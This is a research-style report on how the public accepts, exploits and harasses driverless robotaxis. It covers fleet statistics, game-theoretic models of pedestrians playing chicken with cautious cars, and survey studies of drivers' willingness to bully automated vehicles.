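# Public acceptance and harassment of driverless cars, and whether hostility shapes regulation

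## Driverless cars on public roads and the terms for how people react to them

A driverless car drives itself, with no human at the wheel, within set areas and conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers, who usually hail it with a phone app. Research papers mostly call these cars "autonomous vehicles" or "automated vehicles" (AVs). After years of tests with staff on board, companies began running robotaxis as an ordinary service in American and Chinese cities in the 2020s. Some people step in front of these cars on purpose, cut them off, put traffic cones on their hoods, smash their windows or set them on fire.

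SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Most driver assistance on sale is Level 2, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and step in when the system makes a mistake. At Level 3, the car monitors the road in some conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does all the driving inside its operating area and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, so nobody has to take over. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but no company offers one. This report concerns Level 4 cars. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) classes San Francisco's robotaxis as Level 4 because they cannot yet drive everywhere in all conditions.

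Tesla sells a feature named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs an attentive driver, and also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, in which some cars have no one supervising. When Tesla announced on December 2, 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not made clear whether the count included supervised miles. Three months earlier, the company's figure for unsupervised miles alone was 1 million, as Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The difference matters for studying public behavior because a bystander who blocks a supervised car still has a person to deal with.

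### The operators in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless car service in the United States. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, with about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over those miles. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the cars add about 4 million miles a week, a pace that would put the total well past 300 million by December.

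Ridership has grown just as fast. Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026). When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to riders, Waymo counted 14 cities with fully autonomous trips. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company plans to expand the fleet fivefold by then.

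California publishes unusually detailed figures because its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, collects them from the companies. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses them to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles, so a Californian who obstructs a passing Waymo will quite often be stopping an empty car, and may not know whether it is empty.

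Tesla is a distant second to Waymo. A tracker that relies on crowd-sourced and public data puts Tesla's fleet above 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions, as Kothari points out. Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October, but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally.

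Zoox, which Amazon owns, built its vehicle from scratch as a taxi, with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. It had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and more than half a million people had ridden by July 30, 2026. That day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, granted an exemption that allows Zoox to charge fares. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox still needed state and local approval (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*), and it planned its first paid rides for August, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

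The Chinese operators work on a similar scale. Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu, drove about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026 and had passed 390 million kilometers (about 240 million miles) in total by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, an account of Baidu's results. Apollo Go lists 30 cities, but these range from road tests to fully driverless service, so neither its cities nor its kilometers are directly comparable to Waymo's count of miles with nobody at the wheel. Pony AI's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), list 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. In September, Pony.ai also began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. WeRide, its closest rival, had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an article on Pony.ai from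 a Chinese business news site.

### Why such a car is easy to stop

Anyone can stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it. Laser scanners, radar and cameras measure the position and speed of everything around the car many times a second. Software classifies these objects, for example as pedestrians, cyclists, trucks or traffic cones, and estimates where each could be a few seconds later. A planning program then generates possible paths and, before choosing one, rejects any that would hit something or pass too close to it. When a person steps off the curb, the program rules out continuing straight ahead at the same speed, so the car slows down, brakes, or goes around the person if the next lane is free.

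If the car cannot find a usable path, it stops and stays stopped while the obstacle remains. After a while, the system contacts remote staff, who look through the car's cameras and usually answer a question or suggest a route rather than drive the car themselves. If this does not help, the company sends someone to the car. A prank that takes a few seconds can therefore block a lane for many minutes.

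Putting a traffic cone on the hood exploits the same sequence. On the road, a cone marks a closed lane, so it makes sense for the software to keep the car away from it. On the hood, the cone touches the car right in front of the sensors, and the car cannot get away from it by moving. A taxi driver would get out and remove the cone, but a robotaxi has no driver to do this. Its passengers are not supposed to touch the controls, and a Zoox has no steering wheel.

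Human drivers also nearly always stop for people in the road. But a driver may be looking at a phone, drunk or angry, and can honk, shout and edge forward. The small doubt about whether a driver will stop does much to keep people on the curb. A car that brakes reliably and can't get angry removes much of that doubt.

Robotaxis also stop when nobody has interfered with them. In late March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan, a key city for the company. Apollo Go suspended paid orders across the city, and in November it was still running road tests there to prepare for a phased return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on whether the company can repeat its Wuhan business elsewhere. The article mentions no hostile act. Regulators told companies across the industry to carry out self-inspections, and several slowed their expansion.

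Nordhoff collected letters that San Francisco residents sent to the state regulator, and some describe smaller halts of this kind. One writer complained of "unexpected, reasonless stops in the middle of the roadway and intersections". Inland News Today reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about driverless cars that get in the way of police and other emergency crews. The cars' tendency to stop makes them easy targets and gives their neighbors a reason to dislike them. It also makes the record less reliable, since a passer-by who finds a robotaxi stuck at an intersection can rarely tell whether someone blocked it or its software failed.

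### From acceptance to resistance

Acceptance means willingness to use driverless cars or to share the road with them. A person may never want to ride in one yet have no objection to a fleet operating nearby. Resistance means opposition, which ranges from refusing to ride, to complaining and campaigning, to sabotage.

Nordhoff places acceptance and resistance on a single scale that runs from use to disuse. The scale and its three grades of resistance come from studies of how people respond to new computer systems. Passive resistance consists of excuses and delay. Active resistance means speaking against the technology, asking others to intervene or forming coalitions. Aggressive resistance includes strikes, boycotts and sabotage. By these definitions, a resident who writes to a regulator to oppose robotaxis is an active resister, and someone who slashes a robotaxi's tires is an aggressive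 one. Nordhoff also argues that researchers should not treat resistance as a fault to overcome, because it can grow out of legitimate concerns. This is fair to the letter writers and guards against treating every critic as a vandal, but slashing tires endangers passengers whatever the concern behind it.

The single line works less well for reactions on the street because it was made for people who choose whether to use a system. Most of the commenters in Nordhoff's material had met the cars as other road users, and pedestrians don't have that choice. Attitude and conduct also don't always match, since the same person can ride in a robotaxi one day and walk out in front of one the next, knowing that it will brake. In Nordhoff's framework, resistance requires that people perceive a threat to their safety, their jobs or their city. Someone who blocks a car because it is funny perceives no threat,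 so he is not resisting in this sense, however much trouble he causes.

Acts therefore need their own terms. Harassment covers acts aimed at a driverless car or its passengers and meant to obstruct, damage or frighten. In traffic research, bullying is improper or aggressive driving that impedes or damages another vehicle, such as cutting in or braking hard in front of it, so only someone in or on a vehicle can do it. Griefing, a term from online games for spoiling the game for other players, means provoking or hindering a driverless car for amusement or to see what it does. Exploitation of caution means taking right of way or some other advantage because the car is expected to yield, whether or not the person is hostile.

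A pedestrian who is late for a train crosses in the middle of the block because the approaching car is a robotaxi and will stop. She is exploiting its caution, but she bears it no ill will and would be just as happy if the road were empty. It would not be exploitation if she crossed at a crosswalk where the law gave her priority. If she stopped halfway to watch the car wait, her behavior would be closer to the next case.

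A teenager stands in front of the same car while a friend films. He wants to stop the car for its own sake, whereas the pedestrian stopped it for convenience. This is griefing, and because he means to obstruct the car, it is also harassment. "Griefing" describes his motive and "harassment" describes his act. He may have no opinion about driverless cars, and he might well tell a pollster that he favors them. If a woman is sitting alone in the back at night, she has no way to know that he is joking and no way to drive off.

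A protester then puts a cone on the hood to disable the car because she believes companies are using her city as a laboratory. The car responds as it did to the teenager. Her act is also harassment, since she means to obstruct the car, but her motive makes it aggressive resistance as well. Addressing her complaint might persuade her to stop, which can't be expected of the teenager, who has no complaint.

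The car's sensors record much the same thing in all three cases, an obstacle and a halt, so they don't show the motive, which often remains unknown. Police believe that one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars in Denver about 30 times since September. Stumpf could report what the man did but not why, so the egg-throwing counts as harassment, but it is unclear whether it is also griefing or resistance.

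This raises the questions of how common such acts are, why people commit them, and whether they change public opinion or the law. Surveys collect what people say they would do. Experiments and roadside observation record what people do, but seldom why. Police, court and company files include only what someone noticed and thought worth reporting. Polls track opinion but don't isolate what changed it, and the history of a rule may show that hostility came first without showing that lawmakers acted because of it.

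## What game theory predicts when a car always yields

The best-known prediction about how people would treat driverless cars predates the robotaxi business. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in 2016), Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He argued that crossing a street is a game of chicken that a cautious car will lose.

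### Crossing the street as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and whoever swerves loses, but both would rather lose than crash. A pedestrian at the curb and an approaching driver are in a similar position, since each wants to go first and neither wants a collision. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the pedestrian's first and the driver's second.

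| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would do better by changing course alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. Local custom helps decide which one is usual in a city. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of Rome, where residents walk calmly into traffic that makes tourists hesitate. On most streets the pedestrian waits, even when she has the right of way, because she has far more to lose and can't be sure that the driver will stop.

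A little algebra turns that doubt into a threshold. Let B be what the pedestrian gains by crossing first, C what she loses if the car hits her, and p the probability that the car fails to yield. Waiting is worth 0. Crossing brings B with probability 1 − p and costs C with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p)B − pC

and this is positive only when p is below B/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose that one human driver in 500 would fail to yield. Crossing is then worth 0.998 − 2, or about −1, and she waits. If a driverless car fails only once in 10,000 encounters, crossing is worth about 0.9, and she goes. Both failure rates are illustrative, and both vehicles yield almost every time, but the step from 0.2% to 0.01% reverses her choice.

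If the car always yields, the right-hand column of the table disappears. The pedestrian gets 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, so she has no reason to wait. Yoo and Slavkovik call this the "No Chicken" game in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his article, Millard-Ball (2016) points out that a player can win ordinary chicken by convincing the other player that he would rather die than swerve, but a driverless car can't behave like that. Pedestrians gain by acting unpredictably, since one step off the curb may be enough to make the car brake.

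### Three assumptions about pedestrians

The threshold depends heavily on C, and 1,000 is a low figure. If crossing saves ten seconds, C = 1,000 means that being hit by a car is equivalent to losing less than three hours. With C = 1,000,000, the threshold falls to one in a million, and even a very reliable car might not meet it.

The value of p also varies with the situation. Millard-Ball specifies that the car must have enough distance to brake. Camara and Fox's 2022 review of their own research, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describes a "crash zone" in which neither party can prevent a collision. Its length is the distance the car covers before it reacts plus its braking distance, v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the grip of the tires and g gravity. At 25 miles an hour, with a half-second reaction and μ = 0.7, it is about 15 meters. If a person steps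 out closer than that, the car can't stop in time, however cautious its software.

No pedestrian knows p to a tenth of a percent, because telling 0.2% from 0.01% by experience would take thousands of crossings. People can quickly learn that robotaxis have a reputation for stopping, but that reputation doesn't account for how far away the car is. Someone who trusts it too much may treat p as zero even inside the crash zone.

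At the failure rates above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell driverless cars from human-driven ones would keep waiting until slightly more than half of all cars were driverless. In practice she usually can tell, because most robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so she could pick out the cars that will stop. But on a wide street, a human driver may be coming in the next lane, where the robotaxi's caution doesn't protect her. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which such inconsistency between the two kinds of vehicle could produce more crashes during the transition.

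Millard-Ball's pedestrian also crosses to save time, whereas real people have other motives, which B can include. A teenager who enjoys stopping a robotaxi has a larger B, and at B = 10 the threshold rises to about 1%. Someone who thinks it rude to hold up a stranger may have a negative B, in which case she won't cross however safe the car is. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, show how much depends on such numbers. They modified a game between a cyclist and a driverless car so that yielding was worth 15 or 18 to the cyclist and walking across was worth 0 at best, and in the new equilibrium the cyclist yields. If B can include any motive, the formula can fit any behavior. But we can still test the prediction that people will cross more readily in front of a car they believe to be driverless than in front of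 the same car with a driver.

People don't behave exactly as game theory predicts. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, linked a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of volunteers meet 40 times each. They told both sides to imagine being late for an important meeting. Behavior varied widely between pairs and didn't match the Nash equilibrium. A model that allows for imperfect reasoning had 70% less prediction error than the standard model at marked crossings and 67% less at unmarked ones. This is only limited evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction, because the volunteers had to guess what another person would do, and someone facing a car that always stops doesn't.

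### Cities where pedestrians win, and the jaywalking precedent

In one of three futures Millard-Ball imagines, which he calls pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, and driverless cars slow to a crawl in dense districts and drop their passengers at the edge. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and parents may feel safer letting children play in residential streets, he told TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets says study*. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be like driving through "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". In another future, people keep driving themselves because a human driver still has some power to make pedestrians wait.

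In the remaining future, people exploit the car's caution and governments respond with rules against them. Cities put up fences, remove crosswalks and fine people who cross illegally, and the law makes those people, rather than the manufacturer, liable for most collisions.

All three futures assume that driverless cars are common, and Millard-Ball set his gridlocked Manhattan in 2050. In 2021 Hansen, a magazine editor who had interviewed him, went further and wrote that robotaxis might do well in suburbs but would lose the right of way to pedestrians in places with many of them. Waymo now carries passengers through San Francisco every day, so that forecast has failed at today's fleet sizes. Human drivers still dominate those streets, however, so driverless cars are not yet as common as Millard-Ball assumed.

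American cities have cleared pedestrians out of the way for cars before. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how, around 1910, most people saw the street as a public space open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including children at play. Judges mostly agreed. In 1913, one ruled that Chicago's streets belonged to the city, not to motorists, and in 1921 another Illinois judge struck down a rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Traffic probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Many people wanted to restrict cars. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favored governors, which cap a car's speed, and 161 opposed them.

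Speed made cars worth buying, so motoring groups and manufacturers tried to change what people thought streets were for. They used the word "jaywalker", which most people who knew it found coarse and offensive. By 1930 it was the ordinary term for someone doing what had once been perfectly acceptable. Kansas City had begun arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of history excerpts, and a 1920s Los Angeles traffic ordinance became a template for the country. Los Angeles police later ticketed tens of thousands of pedestrians a year, with fines of up to $250, History News Network reports.

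A fine can deter pedestrians from crossing, as fear of a crash does now. If a pedestrian pays a fine F with probability q, crossing is worth (1 − p)B − pC − qF, and once p is near zero, only the fine can deter her. If crossing saves her 30 seconds and she values her time at $30 an hour, B is 25 cents. A $250 fine then deters her if she expects more than one ticket per 1,000 illegal crossings. Robotaxis film their surroundings, so police with access to the footage could plausibly reach that rate.

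Norton's history is good evidence that an industry can win rules favoring its vehicles over pedestrians, even when judges and juries initially side with the pedestrians. But cars were killing pedestrians in the 1920s, so campaigners could present the new rules as protection. The parallel is weaker for a robotaxi company that asks for fences because its cars yield too readily, since the main benefit would be faster trips.

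### Cars that sometimes press on

Another response is to build a car that doesn't always yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models the encounter as a series of small games of chicken, an approach now known as Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). The model penalizes each of them for lost time and, much more heavily, for a crash, which happens if they reach the meeting point together. The value of each position depends on the four positions that could follow it, so a computer can solve the game by working backward from the end.

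The best strategy for both sides is partly random. At a distance, each nearly always goes fast. As they close in, the chance that either slows down on a given turn rises toward one half. When one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first. Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only signal, the best behavior for both must include some chance that neither slows in time and they collide. A car that poses no such threat can run into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which one pedestrian after another steps out and the car never gets through.

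Even a very small threat can give pedestrians reason to wait. In a single round with B = 1 and C = 1,000, the car would need to press on only slightly more than once in 1,000 encounters. If both sides pressed on with a probability of 1/1,001, they would collide about once in a million encounters. But a large fleet could reach a million contested crossings fairly quickly, and its owner would have planned in advance to hit people at a steady rate. Camara and Fox acknowledge that the law might treat such a programming decision as premeditation, which separates murder from manslaughter.

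They therefore look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often, such as sounding its horn, spraying water at people who block it on purpose, or driving close enough to make them uncomfortable. Hansen doubted that a developer's idea of lurching "safely" toward offenders would work for long, because pedestrians would soon learn that the threat was idle. In 2018 the law commissions of Scotland and of England and Wales asked the public whether a driverless car should ever drive toward a pedestrian who would risk injury by staying put. They noted that a human driver might reasonably edge through a crowd, but not through one that has gathered around a casualty, and that software may not be able to distinguish the two.

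How assertively a car would have to drive depends on how much pedestrians fear a crash, and estimates of that fear vary widely. Camara and Fox found that pairs of volunteers walking toward each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about three seconds. In virtual reality, volunteers with a simulated vehicle approaching them behaved as if a collision were almost infinitely bad. Camara and Fox consider the virtual reality result more realistic because the laboratory had felt like a competition in a safe place.

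*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real vehicle, a one-passenger pod. Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each. For safety, the pod moved at no more than 0.2 meters a second, the volunteers took small steps from tile to tile to match it, and an experimenter on board could cut the motors. As the pod and a volunteer got closer, the volunteer became more likely to slow down, much as the model predicts. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations, but the experimenter repeatedly adjusted the pod's starting point to keep the contests close, so the figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street.

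The best fit again treated a crash as equivalent to losing three seconds, although Soni and Fox had programmed the pod to treat it as equivalent to losing 100. The experimenter made three emergency stops, and the volunteers all said that they were deliberately testing the person at the switch and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The pod's software included a credible threat of collision, but everyone knew that a human would step in first, so those three people behaved as Millard-Ball would expect.

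Yoo and Slavkovik model a fleet in which some cars put people outside the vehicle first, others put their own passengers first, and a pedestrian can't tell which kind is coming. She has reason to cross only if the share of cars that yield is at least (e − a)/(c − a), where a is her payoff in a collision, c her payoff if the car yields and e her payoff for waiting. Setting e = 0, a = −C and c = B gives C/(B + C). With the earlier numbers this is 99.9%, so slightly more than one passenger-first car in 1,000 would keep her from crossing. The difficulty is that the model's passenger-first cars rank a collision above a delay, at least when the collision would not be severe. Companies have made their cars more assertive in traffic, but none advertises a car designed to hit someone rather than wait.

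### Punishing bullies in an online game

A car can also retaliate later, without threatening anyone's safety. In games that the same players repeat, the prospect of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how a car could use this against drivers who force it to give way. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply he can. Their version adds a cap on what the follower can earn. The car chooses its strategy π to

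maximize V_car(π, M(π)) subject to V_driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

where M(π) is the driver's best reply, V is each side's expected payoff and θ is the cap. The car thus makes the driver worse off at the least cost to itself.

They tested the idea in an online game with American participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant steered a car toward a one-lane bridge while a computer-controlled car approached from the other end. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. A round paid 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds the participant took.

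For 18 participants, the computer's car was cautious and backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the other 37, it also backed off, but it honked and, in the next round, crept onto the bridge and blocked them for 18 seconds, which limited their pay for that round to two cents. It went back to normal once they respected the right of way. In the simplified game behind this policy, going first paid about 12 cents and going second about 10, so bullying earned a participant about two cents and cost at least eight in the following round.

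About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. All 16 bullies in the cautious group did it again, whereas 14 of the 31 in the punished group stopped after the first time. A difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.0016. The other 17 bullied at least once more, although most people in the punished group gave up after a few rounds. Only 32% of the cautious group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. Most people in the cautious group knew that they were taking advantage and carried on, and one said the other car was "completely submissive". They also needed a few rounds to discover that it would back off, which fits the idea that people learn p by trying.

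Cooper and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of the honking from that of the delay. They also leave open how the punishment would work alongside a real car's safety features, and their method would need to be much faster to handle realistic driving. Their participants met the same car 20 times in a row, whereas a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may never see it again. A company could record license plates across its whole fleet, but it would then be running a private system of traffic penalties. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for 18 seconds to punish a driver also delays its own passengers and everyone behind it.

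### Cutting in and traffic jams

Drivers can also exploit caution in moving traffic by cutting into the gap ahead of a car that will brake for them. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, models the human driver as a Stackelberg leader who knows for certain that an automated car will make room and assumes that a human driver will not. In the simulation, this driver accepts gaps as short as 12 meters in front of an automated car but needs about 23 meters in front of a human, because the automated car brakes and restores a safe distance within a second or two, while a human who holds his speed stays dangerously close. Experimenters have also measured the gaps that real drivers accept.

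Song then adds this behavior to a model of traffic on a two-kilometer road with a stretch where vehicles change lanes. When half the vehicles are automated, the road's capacity falls by roughly 7%, from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300. The loss is greatest when about 45% of vehicles are automated, because aggressive drivers then meet easy targets most often. Traffic flows better than with human drivers alone only when more than 85% of vehicles are automated.

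The size of the loss depends on some generous assumptions. The traffic model uses gaps of 10 and 30 meters, which makes the exploitable range nearly twice as wide as the one Song derived. It also assumes that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. At 5 seconds the loss shrinks to about 1%, and at 25 it grows to about 9%. In the model, the number of exploitable encounters depends on m(1 − m), where m is the automated share. At a share of 1%, that number is about 4% of its peak, so any capacity loss from today's robotaxi fleets would be too small to notice.

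## What drivers say they would do in surveys and imagined scenarios

In Song's traffic model, aggressive drivers cut in wherever they expect the car behind to brake. Researchers have mostly used scenario surveys to find out how many drivers think this way. These surveys describe or show a situation and ask people how they would act or how they judge it. Researchers have also asked drivers more general questions about their driving and their views on driverless cars. The largest of these surveys dates from 2016, when hardly any drivers had encountered a driverless car.

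### Combative drivers in 11 countries

Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 11,827 drivers online in 11 European countries and held six focus groups, of 48 people in total, in Britain, Poland, Germany and Spain. Most of the team worked at the London School of Economics, and their client was the tire maker Goodyear. At first, 29% of the drivers felt comfortable about driving alongside driverless cars and 41% felt uncomfortable. When the same drivers answered again at the end of the questionnaire, about 20 minutes later, 34% felt comfortable and 32% uncomfortable. The team took this as a sign that familiarity could ease people's concerns. The shift also means that many respondents had no firm view to begin with.

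To find out who welcomed driverless cars, the team built two scales. One combined 14 answers about the cars into a measure of openness to them. The other combined 12 answers about everyday driving and ran from "co-operative" to "combative". Drivers reported, for example, how often they forced their way in when their line of traffic merged with another. A quarter said they did so at least sometimes, and 64% of these drivers were in the top half of the openness scale. The figure for the other drivers works out at about 45%.

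Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see driverless cars as easier to deal with than other people. A member of a British focus group expected the cars to stop every time, "so you're going to mug them right off", slang for making fools of them. But as Ma and Zhang pointed out in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, the survey did not test whether combative drivers would actually take advantage of the cars. Co-operative drivers tend to enjoy negotiating with other people on the road, which they can't do with a driverless car. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from co-operative drivers' reluctance rather than combative drivers' desire to exploit the cars.

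The link between rough driving and openness to driverless cars doesn't hold everywhere either. Li, Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues (2023), in *Yield or not to yield?*, surveyed 465 drivers in Australia and 373 in China. Drivers who reported more traffic violations had a better attitude toward sharing the road with driverless cars in Australia, as in Europe, but a worse one in China.

### Bullying, anger and politeness

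Peng Liu, a human factors researcher at Zhejiang University in China, has led the most sustained attempt to compare how people would treat driverless cars and human drivers. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) presented 495 drivers in China and 503 in South Korea with 11 scenarios in which they could bully another vehicle. The vehicle had a human driver for some participants and was driverless for others. In one scenario, participants were in the middle lane behind a slow car and rated, from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high), how likely they were to overtake it on the right, which is bad manners.

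Overall, participants said they were more likely to bully driverless cars than to bully human drivers. Men, younger people and the Chinese participants were more willing to drive aggressively than women, older people and the Koreans. However, Paschalidis and Chen (2022), in *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles*, note that the scores were low, so the typical participant did not expect to bully anyone very much.

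Drivers who disliked driverless cars were only slightly more likely to say they would bully them. Liu's 2022 talk *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, which covers four of the group's studies, reports a correlation of −0.087 between attitude toward the cars and intention to bully them, which means attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variation in intention. In China alone the correlation was −0.165, or just under 3% of the variation, and in South Korea there was no significant link. Liu's explanation is that general attitudes are poor predictors of specific acts. If this is right, a campaign that makes people like driverless cars may do little to stop drivers from cutting them off.

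Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) studied how onlookers judge bullying in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* They showed 956 people the same video of a car braking hard in front of the vehicle with the camera, telling some that the camera car was driverless and others that it had a human driver. Half the participants judged the front car's behavior without any mention of the victim, and their judgments did not depend on what they had been told about the camera car. The rest judged its behavior "toward the automated vehicle" or "toward the human driver". People asked about the automated vehicle found the braking more acceptable, less risky and less immoral than people asked about the human driver, and felt less anger and disgust.

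All participants had heard whose car it was, so the milder judgment depended on a reminder at the moment of judging. It is unclear whether the version with the reminder or the one without it is closer to real traffic. A robotaxi's sensors constantly remind other drivers what it is, but a driver in a hurry may pay no attention to what kind of car he is cutting off.

People also reported more anger at driverless cars than at human drivers for the same annoying behavior. Liu's group surveyed 622 people, describing behavior such as driving slowly and attributing it to either a human driver or a driverless car. Older participants were less angry than younger ones, and men and women did not differ. Liu also cites a survey by Lee and colleagues (2021) in which people judged the actions of self-driving cars to be unintentional but still chose to react more aggressively to them.

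The group's fourth study found no such difference. It presented nine ordinary traffic situations, such as having a car ahead in the lane. In one experiment, people rated how likely they were to be polite, for example by keeping their distance, and in another how likely they were to be impolite, for example by following closely. Their answers were about the same for driverless and human-driven cars. Liu suggests that people may apply the same etiquette to both, that the label "automated" may not have registered with them, or that they may treat driverless cars worse only when the cars behave badly. The last explanation doesn't fully account for the 2022 video, in which the car with the camera had done nothing wrong. Liu also cites Wong (2019), who found only one difference, that people facing a driverless car were more likely to keep going because they thought they had the right of way.

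In the survey by Li and colleagues, most drivers also said they would be considerate. Participants imagined a driverless car, slightly ahead in the next lane, signaling to move into theirs. They had no obligation to let it in, but 77% of the Australians and 95% of the Chinese said they would probably slow down and give way. About 14% of the Australians and 11% of the Chinese said they would probably speed up to get past, and people who drove aggressively in daily life were more likely to say this. Participants who usually made room for vehicles in the same situation in their everyday driving were more likely to say they would make room for the driverless car too. But the survey measured everyday behavior on a scale of frequency and responses to the driverless car on a scale of likelihood, so the figures don't show whether drivers would treat the driverless car worse than other vehicles.

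### Which drivers change their behavior

An average difference can hide a minority of drivers who change their behavior a lot. Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire about aggressive habits to sort 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups of 12. They had planned to use a driving simulator, but because of the pandemic the drivers watched recordings from it during a video call and said what they would do.

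In six of the scenes, participants followed another car. When that car was driverless, it drove defensively, for example by waiting three seconds after the light turned green and stopping at a yellow light that the human-driven car went through. Ma and Zhang counted an answer as aggressive if the participant wanted to do anything other than keep following, such as overtaking or honking, unless the reason was safety. The odds of an aggressive answer were about five times higher behind the driverless car for aggressive drivers and ten times higher for moderate drivers. The odds did not change significantly for defensive drivers.

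These ratios are large, but the two cars differed in how they drove as well as in how they were labeled. Participants may have been reacting to a three-second wait at a green light, which would annoy them whether a person or a computer was driving. The measure is also too broad, since it counts changing lanes to get around a slow car, which is not bullying.

The other four scenes were a cleaner test, because both kinds of car moved identically and the video stopped before showing what the car would do. In one, the participant wanted to turn left as a car approached at 45 miles an hour from 457 feet, or about seven seconds, away. Only the aggressive group chose to go first significantly more often when the car was driverless, with odds 2.6 times higher. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the kind of car made no significant difference across all 36 drivers, and a direct test found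 no significant difference in how the three groups responded to the two kinds of car. The aggressive group's result had a p-value of 0.04, and testing three groups separately at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive even if the kind of car has no effect.

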